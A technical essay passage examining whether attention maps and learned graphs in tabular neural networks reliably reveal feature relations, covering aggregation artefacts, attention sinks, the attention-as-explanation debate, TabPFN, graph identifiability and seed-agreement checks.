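A network with three layers and eight heads produces 24 maps for every row of data. Dubbeldam and colleagues reduce them to one matrix in the way most of this literature does, by averaging over rows of data, heads and layers. They then set the diagonal to zero, because a feature's weight on itself isn't an edge, and divide each row by its largest remaining entry:

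$$A_{ij} = \frac{\bar a_{ij}}{\max_{m \neq i} \bar a_{im}} \quad (i \neq j).$$

The division corrects for the fact that each row of an attention map sums to one. If a feature has five equally important neighbours, each can have a weight of at most 0.2, while the only neighbour of another feature can have a weight of 0.9. After the division, all six edges have strength 1.

But the division also removes the difference between a strong relation and none. Suppose a feature unrelated to all the others has a weight of 0.98 on itself and weights of 0.012 and 0.008 on two other features. After the diagonal is removed and the row is divided by its largest remaining weight, these two become 1 and 0.67. Every row now contains an edge of full strength, including the rows of features that should have no edges.

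Averaging over heads can hide a relation that only one head captures. Suppose one of eight heads gives feature A a weight of 0.7 and the other seven give it 0.1, while all eight give feature B 0.2. The averages are 0.18 for A and 0.20 for B, so B looks more important. Taking the maximum over heads, the other common choice, gives 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that the two choices can lead to very different explanations of the same model. Averaging over rows of data, as in SAG-VAE, also dilutes a relation that holds for only some patients.

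The order of the steps matters too. Here is one feature's row in two heads, with the two possible results:

| | Weight on itself | Weight on A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average first, then divide | – | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Divide first, then average | – | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Whether A or B has the stronger edge depends on whether the maps are divided or averaged first. If they are divided first, head 1 counts as much as head 2, although head 1 took almost nothing from either feature. Dubbeldam and colleagues describe averaging first in their main text, but the formulas in their appendix divide each map separately. They acknowledge that averaging might obscure some signals, but say they found no strong evidence that combining the maps another way would change their conclusions.

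Language models that generate tables need a further step because they work on tokens (words or pieces of words), and a column can take up several. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Features Deserve Attention*, write each row as text and have the model learn a weighted graph over the tokens, which adjusts its attention. They calculate the link between two columns by averaging the learned weights over all pairs of tokens, one from each column. If one of a column's four tokens has a strong link of 0.8 and the other three have none, the average is 0.2, which is lower than that of a single-token column with a link of 0.3. Zhang and colleagues also supply known dependencies, such as a postcode determining a city, and penalise the model when these links are weak. A strong link between postcode and city in the finished graph is therefore not evidence that the model discovered the dependency.

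### What a weight leaves out

Even if the conversion lost nothing, an entry would record only how much weight a feature received, while the effect on the output also depends on the feature's value. A weight of 0.9 on a value of size 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of size 1 contributes 0.1. The second contribution is about eleven times as large, but the map makes the first feature look nine times as important. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed accounting for the size of the transformed vectors, one of several fixes that *Order in the Court* (2021) lists.

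Different weights can also give the same output. If two features have the same value $v$, their joint contribution is $a_1 v + a_2 v = (a_1 + a_2)v$. Weights of 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 0 and 0.8 all contribute $0.8v$, so we can't tell from the output which of the two features should have the edge. Something similar can happen when two columns in a table measure nearly the same thing, such as body mass index and waist circumference.

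Exact equality isn't needed when there are many features. If a head mixes $p$ features and each value is a list of $n$ numbers, a change in the weights doesn't affect the output when it satisfies $n + 1$ linear equations, one for each number in the output and one to keep the sum of the weights at 1. Such a change always exists when $p$ is greater than $n + 1$. With values of 16 numbers, that includes any table with at least 18 columns. Lopardo and colleagues recount that Brunner and colleagues (2020) split attention weights into an effective part and a remainder for this sort of reason.

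In later layers, the positions themselves no longer stand for single features. Take three features and ignore skip connections. In the first layer, position 1 takes half its content from feature 0 and half from itself, while position 2 keeps its own. In the second layer, position 2 gives 0.8 of its weight to position 1, 0.2 to itself and none to position 0. If values pass through unchanged, position 2 ends up with

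$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

of its content from feature 0 and the same amount from feature 1. Neither map has an entry between 2 and 0, so their average has none either. The weight of 0.8 on position 1 may even be there only because position 1 is carrying feature 0. Multiplying the maps instead of averaging them would recover the 0.4, but real networks transform the values between layers, so the product isn't a reliable measure either.

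### Attention sinks

A feature's attention weights must sum to one even when the other features provide nothing useful. Dubbeldam and colleagues expect the weight to go on the diagonal in that case, so they remove the diagonal before comparing features. A skip connection makes this less certain because it carries over the feature's own state anyway. The weight could just as well go to any position whose value has little effect on the output.

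Language models can give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, which researchers call an attention sink. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the sink as a place to put weight when no other token is relevant, and reports that it sometimes takes 20 to 50 per cent of all attention, even when the first token is a meaningless start marker. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted a fixed token at different positions during training. The inserted token became the sink when it was near the start of the text, but beyond about the sixteenth position the first token became the sink again. The sink's values also varied much less than those of other tokens, which fits the idea that a sink passes on little information about the text.

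How far this carries over to tables depends on why sinks form. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), they form because tokens in text models cannot attend to later tokens, so every token can attend to the first one, which can attend only to itself. Attention between columns normally has no such restriction. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in one family of models to three interacting components, two of which involve learned biases and position codes that a table model may lack. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink, but the paper concludes that no single mechanism explains all sinks and cites reports of similar patterns in image models. Sinks in attention between features therefore seem quite possible, though none of these experiments used tables.

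A sink in a feature map would look like a hub. Suppose every feature gives 0.4 of its weight to one unimportant column and 0.2 to its single true neighbour. Dividing by the row maximum turns these into 1 and 0.5, and in the resulting graph every other column appears to depend on the unimportant one. Someone who finds such a column should check its values as well as its weights. If the values hardly change from one patient to the next, the column can't be adding much information about the patient to the other features.

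Deleting the column may remove information the model uses. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink in models of images and text encodes structured, global information that affects their output. The alternative is to change the model so that it relies less on a sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) surveys several ways to do this, including gates on the attention output and modified versions of the softmax.

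### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers had used attention weights to explain models' predictions for years before Jain and Wallace (2019) objected in *Attention is not Explanation*. They tested models on eight text classification datasets and two question-answering tasks, and found that the weights correlated only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, which agreed well with each other. One was the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the word's representation changes. The other was the change in output when the word is left out. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) give the fullest account of the objection, and the best-known reply to it, in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

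Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would give nearly the same prediction. They shuffled the trained weights, and also searched for weights as far from the originals as possible. Both methods often worked, and Jain and Wallace concluded that the original weights couldn't be a faithful explanation if very different ones would have given nearly the same prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019) removed words to see how quickly the model's decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that ranking the words by weight and gradient together predicted these flips better than ranking them by weight alone. Lopardo and colleagues read Serrano and Smith as finding that attention is a noisy guide to importance, a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace's.

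Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but not the search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its weights with parameters that were trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace changed the weights directly, one text at a time. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights lead to the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could offer an explanation without being the only one.

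Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole model, an adversary, to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. They did this for four tasks, leaving out two on news texts because equal weights had worked nearly as well as learned ones there. Adversaries were harder to obtain than Jain and Wallace's hand-made alternatives. Still, on each of the four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found one that classified about as well as the original, although its attention weights differed by more than 0.4 on average, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69.

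Their most interesting experiment tested whether the weights were any use to another model. They trained a simple network that saw each word without its neighbours, and combined its outputs using weights from elsewhere. The scores are F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
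| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network, and on three tasks the adversary's were much worse. On the long reviews, the adversary's weights were nearly useless to the simple network, even though the adversary itself still classified with an F1 score of 0.905. Ordinary training had thus found weights that contain information about which words matter, although accurate prediction didn't require such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concede that their adversaries should worry anyone who wants one true account of how a model reached its prediction.

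Lopardo and colleagues approached the question with algebra. They studied a network with one attention layer and a linear output, which classifies a text as positive or negative. For one head, the gradient with respect to $e_t$, the list of numbers representing word $t$, is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \Big[ W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell \big(v_t - \textstyle\sum_s \alpha_s v_s\big) W_k^\top q \Big].$$

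Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight, $q$ is the query used for classification, $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn $e_t$ into a value and a key, and $W_\ell$ is the output layer. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the word's value while its weight stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing its weight, and it vanishes when the word's value equals the weighted average. Because $\alpha_t$ multiplies both terms, weights and gradients can be correlated to some extent in this network. But the expression in brackets can be close to zero or push the prediction down, and the weight alone does not indicate whether either is happening.

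Suppose one word has an attention weight of 0.6 and contributes $W_\ell v_t = -1$ per unit of weight, while another has a weight of 0.4 and contributes 2. The output is $-0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2$, which is positive even though the word with more attention lowers it. If the first word contributed 0 per unit of weight, its weight of 0.6 would have no direct effect on the output.

Lopardo and colleagues derived a similar result for LIME, a method that removes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. A word's LIME score is roughly proportional to

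$$W_\ell\,(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t}),$$

where $h$ marks the token that replaces a removed word. The score therefore includes the value and the output layer, which the attention weight leaves out, but it also depends on the choice of replacement. The analysis covers a single layer without skip connections, and Lopardo and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to deeper networks. Since depth adds mixing between positions, I would expect weights to be harder to interpret there, not easier.

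Later work has not settled the matter for language models, though fewer people now rely on attention weights alone. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions telling a language model not to use a certain word. Where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received on average 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, so these averages could not explain why it failed. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still defends attention as a partial explanation of a model's predictions about which laws apply to a case, but tests this by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking how the prediction changes.

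### What carries over to feature graphs

The dispute about attention in language models is mostly about which words a prediction depends on. For a table, the matching question is which columns the target depends on, and this involves only the target's row of the attention map. With ten columns including the target, that row covers 9 of the 45 pairs. The other 36 pairs are between input features, and evidence about which inputs matter for the prediction doesn't show whether the two features in such a pair are related.

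Jain and Wallace's point that different attention weights can give the same predictions is a stronger objection to a claim about the data than to an explanation of a decision. A decision can have several acceptable explanations, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention as *an* explanation is reasonable for text. But a table's conditional dependencies have only one correct graph. If two models predict equally well and their attention maps give different graphs, at least one graph is wrong, and we can't tell which from the predictions.

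A feature graph averages attention weights over many rows of data, so small changes that differ between rows may cancel. Jain and Wallace's experiments lacked this safeguard because they could choose new weights for each text. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary used one set of parameters for the whole dataset and still produced very different weights, so averaging alone offers little protection. Their experiment with the simple network is more encouraging, because it suggests that trained weights can pick out informative inputs. It supports reading the target's row of the attention map as a rough list of useful features, but not reading the rest of the map as a graph.

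### Pictures and column names

Dubbeldam and colleagues looked at how the designers of nine tabular methods supported their learned maps or matrices. Six of the nine are graph neural networks, which use message passing, and the other three use attention.

| Evidence | Methods |
|---|---|
| Correlation with feature importance | FT-Transformer |
| Picture, synthetic data | TabNet, Table2Graph |
| Picture, images of handwritten digits | SAINT |
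| Picture, real tables | FiGNN, T2G-Former, DRSA-Net, INCE, MPCFIN |

Eight of the nine therefore rely on a picture as evidence. The five that use real tables also make the usual argument from column names. The two synthetic tests provide little evidence about relations between inputs, because their input features are independent of one another and related only to the target. For SAINT, the evidence is that the attention map resembles the digit in the image.

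That argument is weak if the reader could explain many wrong edges too. Suppose one pair in ten is a true edge, and a knowledgeable reader can find a plausible story for 90 per cent of the true edges and 60 per cent of the other pairs. A pair with a plausible story then has a probability of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.14$$

of being a true edge, up from 0.10 before anyone told the story. The numbers are invented, since papers that show a heat map and discuss a few bright cells don't measure such rates. A fairer test would be to ask a specialist to pick the learned graph out of a set of graphs with the same columns and the same number of randomly placed edges. She could also write down the links she expects before seeing the graph.

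The designers of FT-Transformer found that its averaged attention ranked features by importance much as integrated gradients did. Integrated gradients is an attribution method that adds up gradients between a reference input and the real one. This is better evidence than a picture, but attribution methods disagree among themselves, so agreement with one is limited support. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn against treating an attribution as a causal effect. Even perfect agreement would test only the importance of single features, not the edges between them. When Dubbeldam and colleagues compared FT-Transformer's map with known graphs, its edges matched them at close to chance level.

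### Reading the attention of tabular foundation models

The same questions now arise for tabular foundation models, which are trained once on many tables and then applied to new ones. The best known, TabPFN, learned from millions of synthetic tables. Given a table with some labelled rows, it predicts the missing labels without further training. It alternates between attention across rows and attention across features, and the attention across features looks like a ready-made graph of feature relations.

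In practice, an attention weight often isn't an edge between two features. Dubbeldam and colleagues left TabPFN, LimiX and TabICL out of their comparison for this reason. TabPFN and LimiX encode features in groups. If ten columns form five groups of two, the attention map has five positions. Each entry between two groups then covers four pairs of columns, and the five pairs inside the groups have no entry. TabICL keeps the features separate but adds a code for their position, which changes the attention map for reasons unrelated to the data.

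In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) switched off the grouping, to give every column its own position, and the step in which TabPFN adds and drops features. Their model handles tables with tens of thousands of columns, such as gene measurements from a few hundred cancer patients. They average the attention maps over table rows, heads and layers, and use the label's row of the result as a measure of feature importance. They call this attention towards the label, but in the usual layout the label's row contains the weights that the label places on the features. The weights that the features place on the label are in the label's column and can be quite different, so anyone repeating the analysis should check which of the two they have.

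On synthetic data with known predictive features, Kolberg and colleagues found that attention recovered those features about as well as a random forest's importance scores did. This is good evidence that the label's row can identify useful features, at least in data of that kind. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) reports similar results for TabPFN. Hu and Ghelichi generated tables with two informative features and added random ones, up to 512 features in total. The two informative features still received the most attention. In a smaller table with six random features, SHAP also ranked the informative ones highest.

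In Hu and Ghelichi's maps, attention went mainly to the label in the third layer, spread across the features in the middle layers, and was concentrated on the two informative features by the twelfth and last layer. Averaging over layers mixes these stages. Their measure also adds up the attention a feature receives from every position, including the random features. If a random feature places most of its attention weight on an informative one, the informative feature's score rises, even though the two are independent by construction. The score can therefore correctly identify which features matter while the same map suggests edges that don't exist.

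For real cancer data, Kolberg and colleagues went back to names. They took the ten features with the highest attention for each cancer and searched the medical literature for links:

| Cancer | Directly linked to this cancer | Linked to cancer in general | No known link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ovarian | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Low-grade glioma | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Sarcoma | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The breast cancer list is impressive and includes ESR1, the gene for an oestrogen receptor. The glioma list is much less impressive. Kolberg and colleagues suggest that researchers may have studied some of these cancers less, but allow that unstable attention could also be the reason. They also note that many genes are strongly correlated, so a gene can help prediction without causing anything, and they advise caution with real biomedical data. Two correlated genes with nearly equal values could also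 share their weight in any proportion, which alone could keep an important gene out of the top ten. Cancer researchers have published on a very large number of genes, so the counts would be easier to judge next to the same literature search for ten random genes.

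## Whether training can determine the graph at all

Different attention maps can give the same predictions, and so can different graphs in a model that learns one explicitly. A graph is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, so that no other graph would do equally well. Otherwise, the graph the model learns depends partly on its random starting values, the penalty on edges or details of the architecture. More rows of the same kind don't help, because the competing graphs would do equally well on those too.

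### What the best predictions leave open

Manenti, Zambon and Alippi (2024), in *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty*, study graphs that vary from one example to the next, as a road network does when roads close and reopen. Each example has its own graph $A$ with distribution $P_A^*$, and the output depends on the input and the graph:

$$A \sim P_A^*, \qquad y = f^*(x, A).$$

The model has the same form, with a learned distribution over graphs $P_A^\theta$ and a learned function $f_\psi$, where $\theta$ contains the edge probabilities and $\psi$ the weights of the rest of the network. Because the graph is random, the model's output for a given $x$ is a distribution, $P^{\theta,\psi}_{y\mid x}$. To get a single prediction, the user summarises this distribution by one value $T$. The best choice is the median if the loss is absolute error and the mean if it is squared error.

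Their Proposition 4.1 is that the expected prediction loss $\mathcal{L}^{\text{point}}$ reaches its minimum whenever the model's summary equals the true one,

$$T\big[P^{\theta,\psi}_{y\mid x}\big] = T\big[P^{*}_{y\mid x}\big] \quad \text{for almost every } x,$$

and that the implication between good predictions and the right distribution therefore runs in one direction only:

$$P^{\theta,\psi}_{y\mid x} = P^{*}_{y\mid x} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{L}^{\text{point}} \text{ is minimal}, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{point}} \text{ is minimal} \;\not\Rightarrow\; P^{\theta,\psi}_{y\mid x} = P^{*}_{y\mid x}.$$

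Many distributions share a median or a mean, so a model can make the best possible predictions with the wrong edge probabilities, even if its function $f_\psi$ is exactly right.

Manenti and colleagues show this in a simulation with 12 nodes, in which each possible edge is present with probability 0.75. They gave the model the correct function and the correct list of possible edges, and varied only the edges' shared probability, from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.025. For each input they sampled 32 graphs and predicted the median output. All probabilities from 0.725 to 1 gave statistically equivalent absolute errors, so a model in which the edges are always present predicted as well as the true one. The errors may level off at 0.725 because outputs in this simulation also depend on paths of two edges. Both edges of a path are present more than half the time only if each has a probability above $\sqrt{0.5}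 \approx 0.71$.

### An edge that is present 75 per cent of the time

A case with one possible edge shows where the information is lost. Let $y = A \cdot x$ with $x = 1$, and let the edge be present in 75 per cent of examples, so that $y$ is 1 in those examples and 0 in the rest. The model computes $\hat y = wAx$, where $w$ is a weight and the edge is present with probability $\theta$.

| Edge probability $\theta$ | Weight $w$ | Median prediction | Absolute error | Mean prediction | Squared error |
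|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (the truth) | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.55 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 0.60 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.188 |

With the weight fixed at 1, every edge probability above 0.5 gives a median of 1 and the same absolute error of 0.25. Squared error does better because its minimum is at the true probability of 0.75. But when a real network also learns its weights, squared error determines only the product $w\theta$, so a permanent edge with a weaker effect predicts exactly as well as a strong edge that is present only some of the time.

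Confusing 0.75 with 1 may be harmless to someone who only wants to know whether an edge exists. An edge present in 40 per cent of examples is a bigger problem, because the median of $y$ is then 0 and, under absolute error, every edge probability below 0.5 does equally well, including zero. A relation that holds for a minority of patients could therefore disappear from the graph without making the predictions worse.

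Many models train on a slightly different loss, which settles the question but gives the wrong answer. They make a separate prediction from each sampled graph and average the errors, instead of first combining the predictions into a mean or median. In the illustration, the expected squared error of a prediction from one sampled graph is

$$(w\theta - 0.75)^2 + w^2\theta(1-\theta) + 0.1875.$$

The middle term is the extra variance from sampling the graph. Training can remove it without losing accuracy only by making the edge certain, so the minimum is at $\theta = 1$ and $w = 0.75$. NRI's objective also averages over sampled graphs, but each of its springs is either present or absent for a whole trajectory, so near-certain edges are appropriate there.

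Manenti, Zambon and Alippi (2025) compared several losses in the later conference version of *Learning Latent Graph Structures and their Uncertainty*. With a common squared-error loss, the learned edge probabilities were off by 0.087 on average, compared with 0.009 for the loss they recommend. The squared prediction errors were 0.161 and 0.159, so the two models would have looked almost the same to anyone comparing only their predictions.

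### Matching the whole distribution of outputs

Their remedy is to compare the model's whole output distribution with the true one:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{dist}}(\theta, \psi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Delta\big(P^*_{y\mid x},\, P^{\theta,\psi}_{y\mid x}\big)\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Under certain conditions, a model with $\mathcal{L}^{\text{dist}} = 0$ has the right distribution over graphs, $P_A^\theta = P_A^*$, and makes the best possible point predictions (Theorem 5.2).

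In practice, Manenti and colleagues sample several graphs for each input and compute an output from each. The loss is the average similarity between pairs of these outputs, minus twice their average similarity to the observed value. It therefore rewards outputs that are close to the data and penalises outputs that are too much alike. In the illustration with $w = 1$, let the similarity be 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones. The loss is then

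$$\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2 - 2\big[0.75\,\theta + 0.25\,(1-\theta)\big] = 2\theta^2 - 3\theta + 0.5,$$

which has its minimum at $\theta = 0.75$. A free weight no longer causes trouble, because the model has to produce ones and zeros in the right proportions and a weight of 0.75 can't produce a one.

The theorem requires that different graphs give different outputs for at least some of the inputs that occur. For such an input, each output comes from exactly one graph, so the frequency of the output is the frequency of the graph. This holds at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0$ the output is 0 with or without the edge. If $x$ were the dose of a drug that nobody in the records took, training could not recover the edge with any loss. It also could not determine which edge is present if $y = A_1x_1 + A_2x_2$ and the columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal, because either edge alone would give the same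 output. According to Manenti and colleagues, simple graph networks meet the theorem's condition except in pathological cases. Columns that are nearly equal would still make the graphs hard to separate with a limited number of rows.

The rest of the model also has to be right. The learned family of distributions must include the true one, and $f_\psi$ must equal $f^*$. Manenti and colleagues tested how much this matters by multiplying each parameter of the true function by a random factor, then training only the edge probabilities:

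| Largest change to a parameter | Average error in edge probability | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.009 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.012 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.028 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.047 | 0.28 |

They also trained a general-purpose graph network that could not represent the true function exactly. Even in the worst run, the edge probabilities between different nodes were off by less than 0.03 on average. These results suggest that the learned graph can tolerate moderate errors in the function, though they come from one small simulated system with 35,000 examples.

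In the theorem's formula, $y = f^*(x, A)$, the graph is the only source of randomness in the output once the input is known. Blood pressure readings in hospital records also vary because of measurement error and other factors, a case these tests don't cover. A model without a term for such noise could match the spread of the readings by adding edges that appear in some sampled graphs but not others.

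### When present and absent edges swap places

Manenti and colleagues give a short counterexample to show why $f_\psi$ has to equal $f^*$. Suppose the model computes

$$f_\psi(x, A) = f^*(x, 1 - A),$$

where $1 - A$ has an edge wherever $A$ has none, and suppose it learns the probability that an edge is absent instead of present. In the illustration, this model computes $y = (1 - A)x$ with $\theta = 0.25$. It outputs 1 in 75 per cent of examples, just as the true system does, so the two output distributions match perfectly while every edge in the matrix has the wrong meaning. If the true graph were known, a fully reversed ranking would have an AUROC of 0.

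NRI's arbitrary edge types have the same problem, with more labels. If there are four types, each with its own network, they can be numbered in 24 ways that all predict equally well. Fixing one type as a non-edge prevents present and absent edges from being swapped. The remaining types can still be swapped with each other, which matters when the goal is to learn what kind of relation an edge represents.

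*Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the swap by multiplying each message by an edge strength $W_{ji} \geq 0$, so a strength of zero removes the message. Training still can't determine the scale of the strengths, because doubling all of them and halving every message leaves the predictions unchanged. Since one network computes the messages for all pairs, this rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the edges, which Sun and colleagues use to score their graphs. If each pair had its own message network, training could rescale each edge separately, and even the ranking would mean little.

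### Decoders that ignore the graph

Training cannot determine the graph if the decoder ignores it, because every graph then gives the same predictions. Ignoring the graph can reduce accuracy very little over a single time step. If a spring gives a particle a constant acceleration $a$, a decoder that ignores the spring misplaces the particle by $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after time $t$. The error after ten steps is 100 times as large as after one step, and the squared error is 10,000 times as large.

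Kipf and colleagues report prediction errors that fit this account. In their charged-particle simulation, over one step, a decoder that linked every pair of particles without edge types had a squared error 5 per cent higher than a decoder with the true graph. Over 20 steps, its error was 62 per cent higher. In the spring simulation, the relative gap was already very large after one step, though both errors were tiny. How much ignoring the graph increases a decoder's error depends on the system and on the length of the prediction.

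Training NRI to predict ten steps ahead helps keep the decoder from ignoring the graph, because small errors from missing interactions build up over those steps. Using a separate network for each edge type also helps. A single network given the type as an extra input could learn to give that input almost no weight. With separate networks, the type has no effect only if the networks learn to compute the same messages, which seems less likely to happen by accident. Even with these measures, Kipf and colleagues found that much higher learning rates often produced decoders that ignored the graph.

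The resulting matrix can still look plausible. If the predictions don't depend on the graph, the KL term is the only part of NRI's objective that still affects the edge probabilities, and it pulls them to the prior. With the prior for the walking data, every pair would have a 0.91 probability of having no edge, so the graph would be sparse even though the recordings had no influence on it. Identical probabilities for all pairs are therefore a warning sign. A model with no prior or penalty would instead keep edge values close to its random starting values.

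If a decoder receives latents that already describe each feature well, it may be able to rebuild the row without passing messages between features. Models for tables can't avoid this problem by predicting further into the future. Restricting the latents, or hiding some values and predicting them from the others, makes the decoder more likely to use the graph.

### Causes that nobody measured

Even matching the whole distribution can't identify the right explanation when a common cause is missing from the data. Let $h$ be an unmeasured standard normal variable, such as the severity of an illness, and let

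$$x_0 = 0.8\,h + 0.6\,e_0, \qquad x_1 = 0.8\,h + 0.6\,e_1,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_1$ are independent standard normal noise. The two columns have variance 1 and correlation 0.64. A direct effect, $x_1 = 0.64\,x_0 + 0.77\,e$, gives the same joint distribution up to rounding. The data claim for an edge between $x_0$ and $x_1$ is correct in both cases, because the recorded columns do depend on each other. The causal claim is correct only in the second.

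A hidden cause can also fill a graph with edges. If it affects ten columns in the way described above, all 45 pairs are conditionally dependent given the other columns, each with a partial correlation of about 0.10. The graph would show these pairs as a dense cluster only if the threshold for drawing an edge were low enough. Someone who finds such a cluster should consider whether one unrecorded cause, such as which hospital or laboratory took the measurements, could explain it.

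Sun and colleagues removed 10 or 30 per cent of the nodes from simulated data and tested how well their model recovered the edges among the rest. For particles joined by springs, it recovered all the remaining edges in each of three random draws. For simulated neurons with 10 per cent of the nodes hidden, the AUPRC was 0.95 and 0.97 in two draws and 0.05 in the third. When they kept all the particles but hid their velocities, the AUROC fell to 0.55, close to chance.

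The result for springs is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Sun and colleagues used long, noise-free trajectories, in which the timing of movements helps to separate direct from indirect influence. Their graphs were also sparse, so a hidden node usually affected only a few others. In a medical table, by contrast, each patient may have only one row, and age or severity of illness can affect nearly every column.

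### Retraining before any benchmark

Some of these failures can be detected without knowing the true graph. The simplest check is to retrain the model from different random starting values, called seeds, and compare the learned graphs, which shows how much the graph depends on the training process. Retraining on resampled data, such as rows drawn at random with replacement, shows how much the graph depends on which patients were in the table. For time series, it is better to resample whole trajectories, because neighbouring time points are not independent.

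The comparison should be edge by edge. In a graph of 100 nodes where 4 per cent of the pairs have an edge, two random graphs agree on 92 per cent of all pairs, nearly always because both have no edge there. The Jaccard similarity is more informative. It is the number of edges that both graphs contain divided by the number that at least one contains, which is about 0.02 for these two random graphs. If the model has interchangeable edge types, the user has to match their labels before comparing, because otherwise two identical groupings can appear to disagree completely.

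Published work often uses three seeds, which may be too few. On one of Sun and colleagues' networks of ten simulated neurons, their model had a mean AUPRC of 0.71 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Since the maximum is 1, two runs must have been almost perfect and the third must have scored about 0.13. By the same arithmetic, the third run's AUROC was about 0.36, worse than chance. If one run in three fails like this, the chance of seeing no failures is 30 per cent with three seeds and less than 2 per cent with ten.

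Another check is to replace the learned graph with others, retrain the rest of the model and compare the predictions on fresh data.

| Graph that predicts as well as the learned one | What follows |
|---|---|
| Random graph with the same number of edges | Prediction gave training little reason to choose these edges |
| Full graph | Leaving edges out didn't improve prediction, so missing edges may come from the prior or penalty |
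| Fixed graph from background knowledge | The data don't favour the learned graph over the known one |

Kipf and colleagues' basketball model fails the test with the full graph, while their walking model passes it for long-range prediction. Passing is only modest evidence, because a learned graph can beat a random one if it has some useful edges among many wrong ones.

Sun and colleagues trained a version of their model with the true graph of 100 nodes in place of the learned one. This version had a higher root-mean-square error on all four simulated systems. On a simulated gene network, the error was almost three times as high, 0.0105 against 0.0036. A probable reason is that the true graph's matrix contained only ones and zeros, while in three of the four systems the effect of a neighbour depends on how many neighbours a node has. Learned edge strengths can represent this dependence. A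 fairer comparison would fix which edges exist and let training adjust their strengths.

Ranking different models by how well they predict cannot replace these checks. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, MTGNN, a general time-series model that learns a graph as it trains, had the lowest prediction error on the gene network (0.0027), but its graph had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

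### Why agreement is necessary but not sufficient

As with attention maps, two runs that predict equally well but give clearly different graphs can't both be right. The whole matrix can therefore be trusted only if the runs agree on it, though a few strong edges may still be trustworthy if the runs agree on those and differ on the rest. A disagreement counts against the graph only when the runs have similar prediction errors, because a run with a much higher error may have trained badly.

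Sun and colleagues chose their sparsity penalty by measuring agreement between seeds, without looking at the true graphs. They kept the strongest 4 per cent of the edges for each of three seeds, then averaged the Jaccard similarity over pairs of seeds. When they later checked against the true graphs, the penalty with the highest agreement gave an AUPRC of 1.00 on all four simulated systems with 100 nodes, and 0.89 on simulated brain scans. This is good evidence that agreement is useful for choosing between settings of one model.

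Other settings in the same experiment show how misleading it can be:

| System | Penalty | Agreement across seeds | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | $10^{-7}$ | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Springs | $10^{-5}$ | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Oscillators | $10^{-8}$ | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Oscillators | $10^{-5}$ | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Neurons | $10^{-9}$ | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Neurons | $10^{-5}$ | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Brain scans | $10^{-5}$ | 0.55 | 0.89 |

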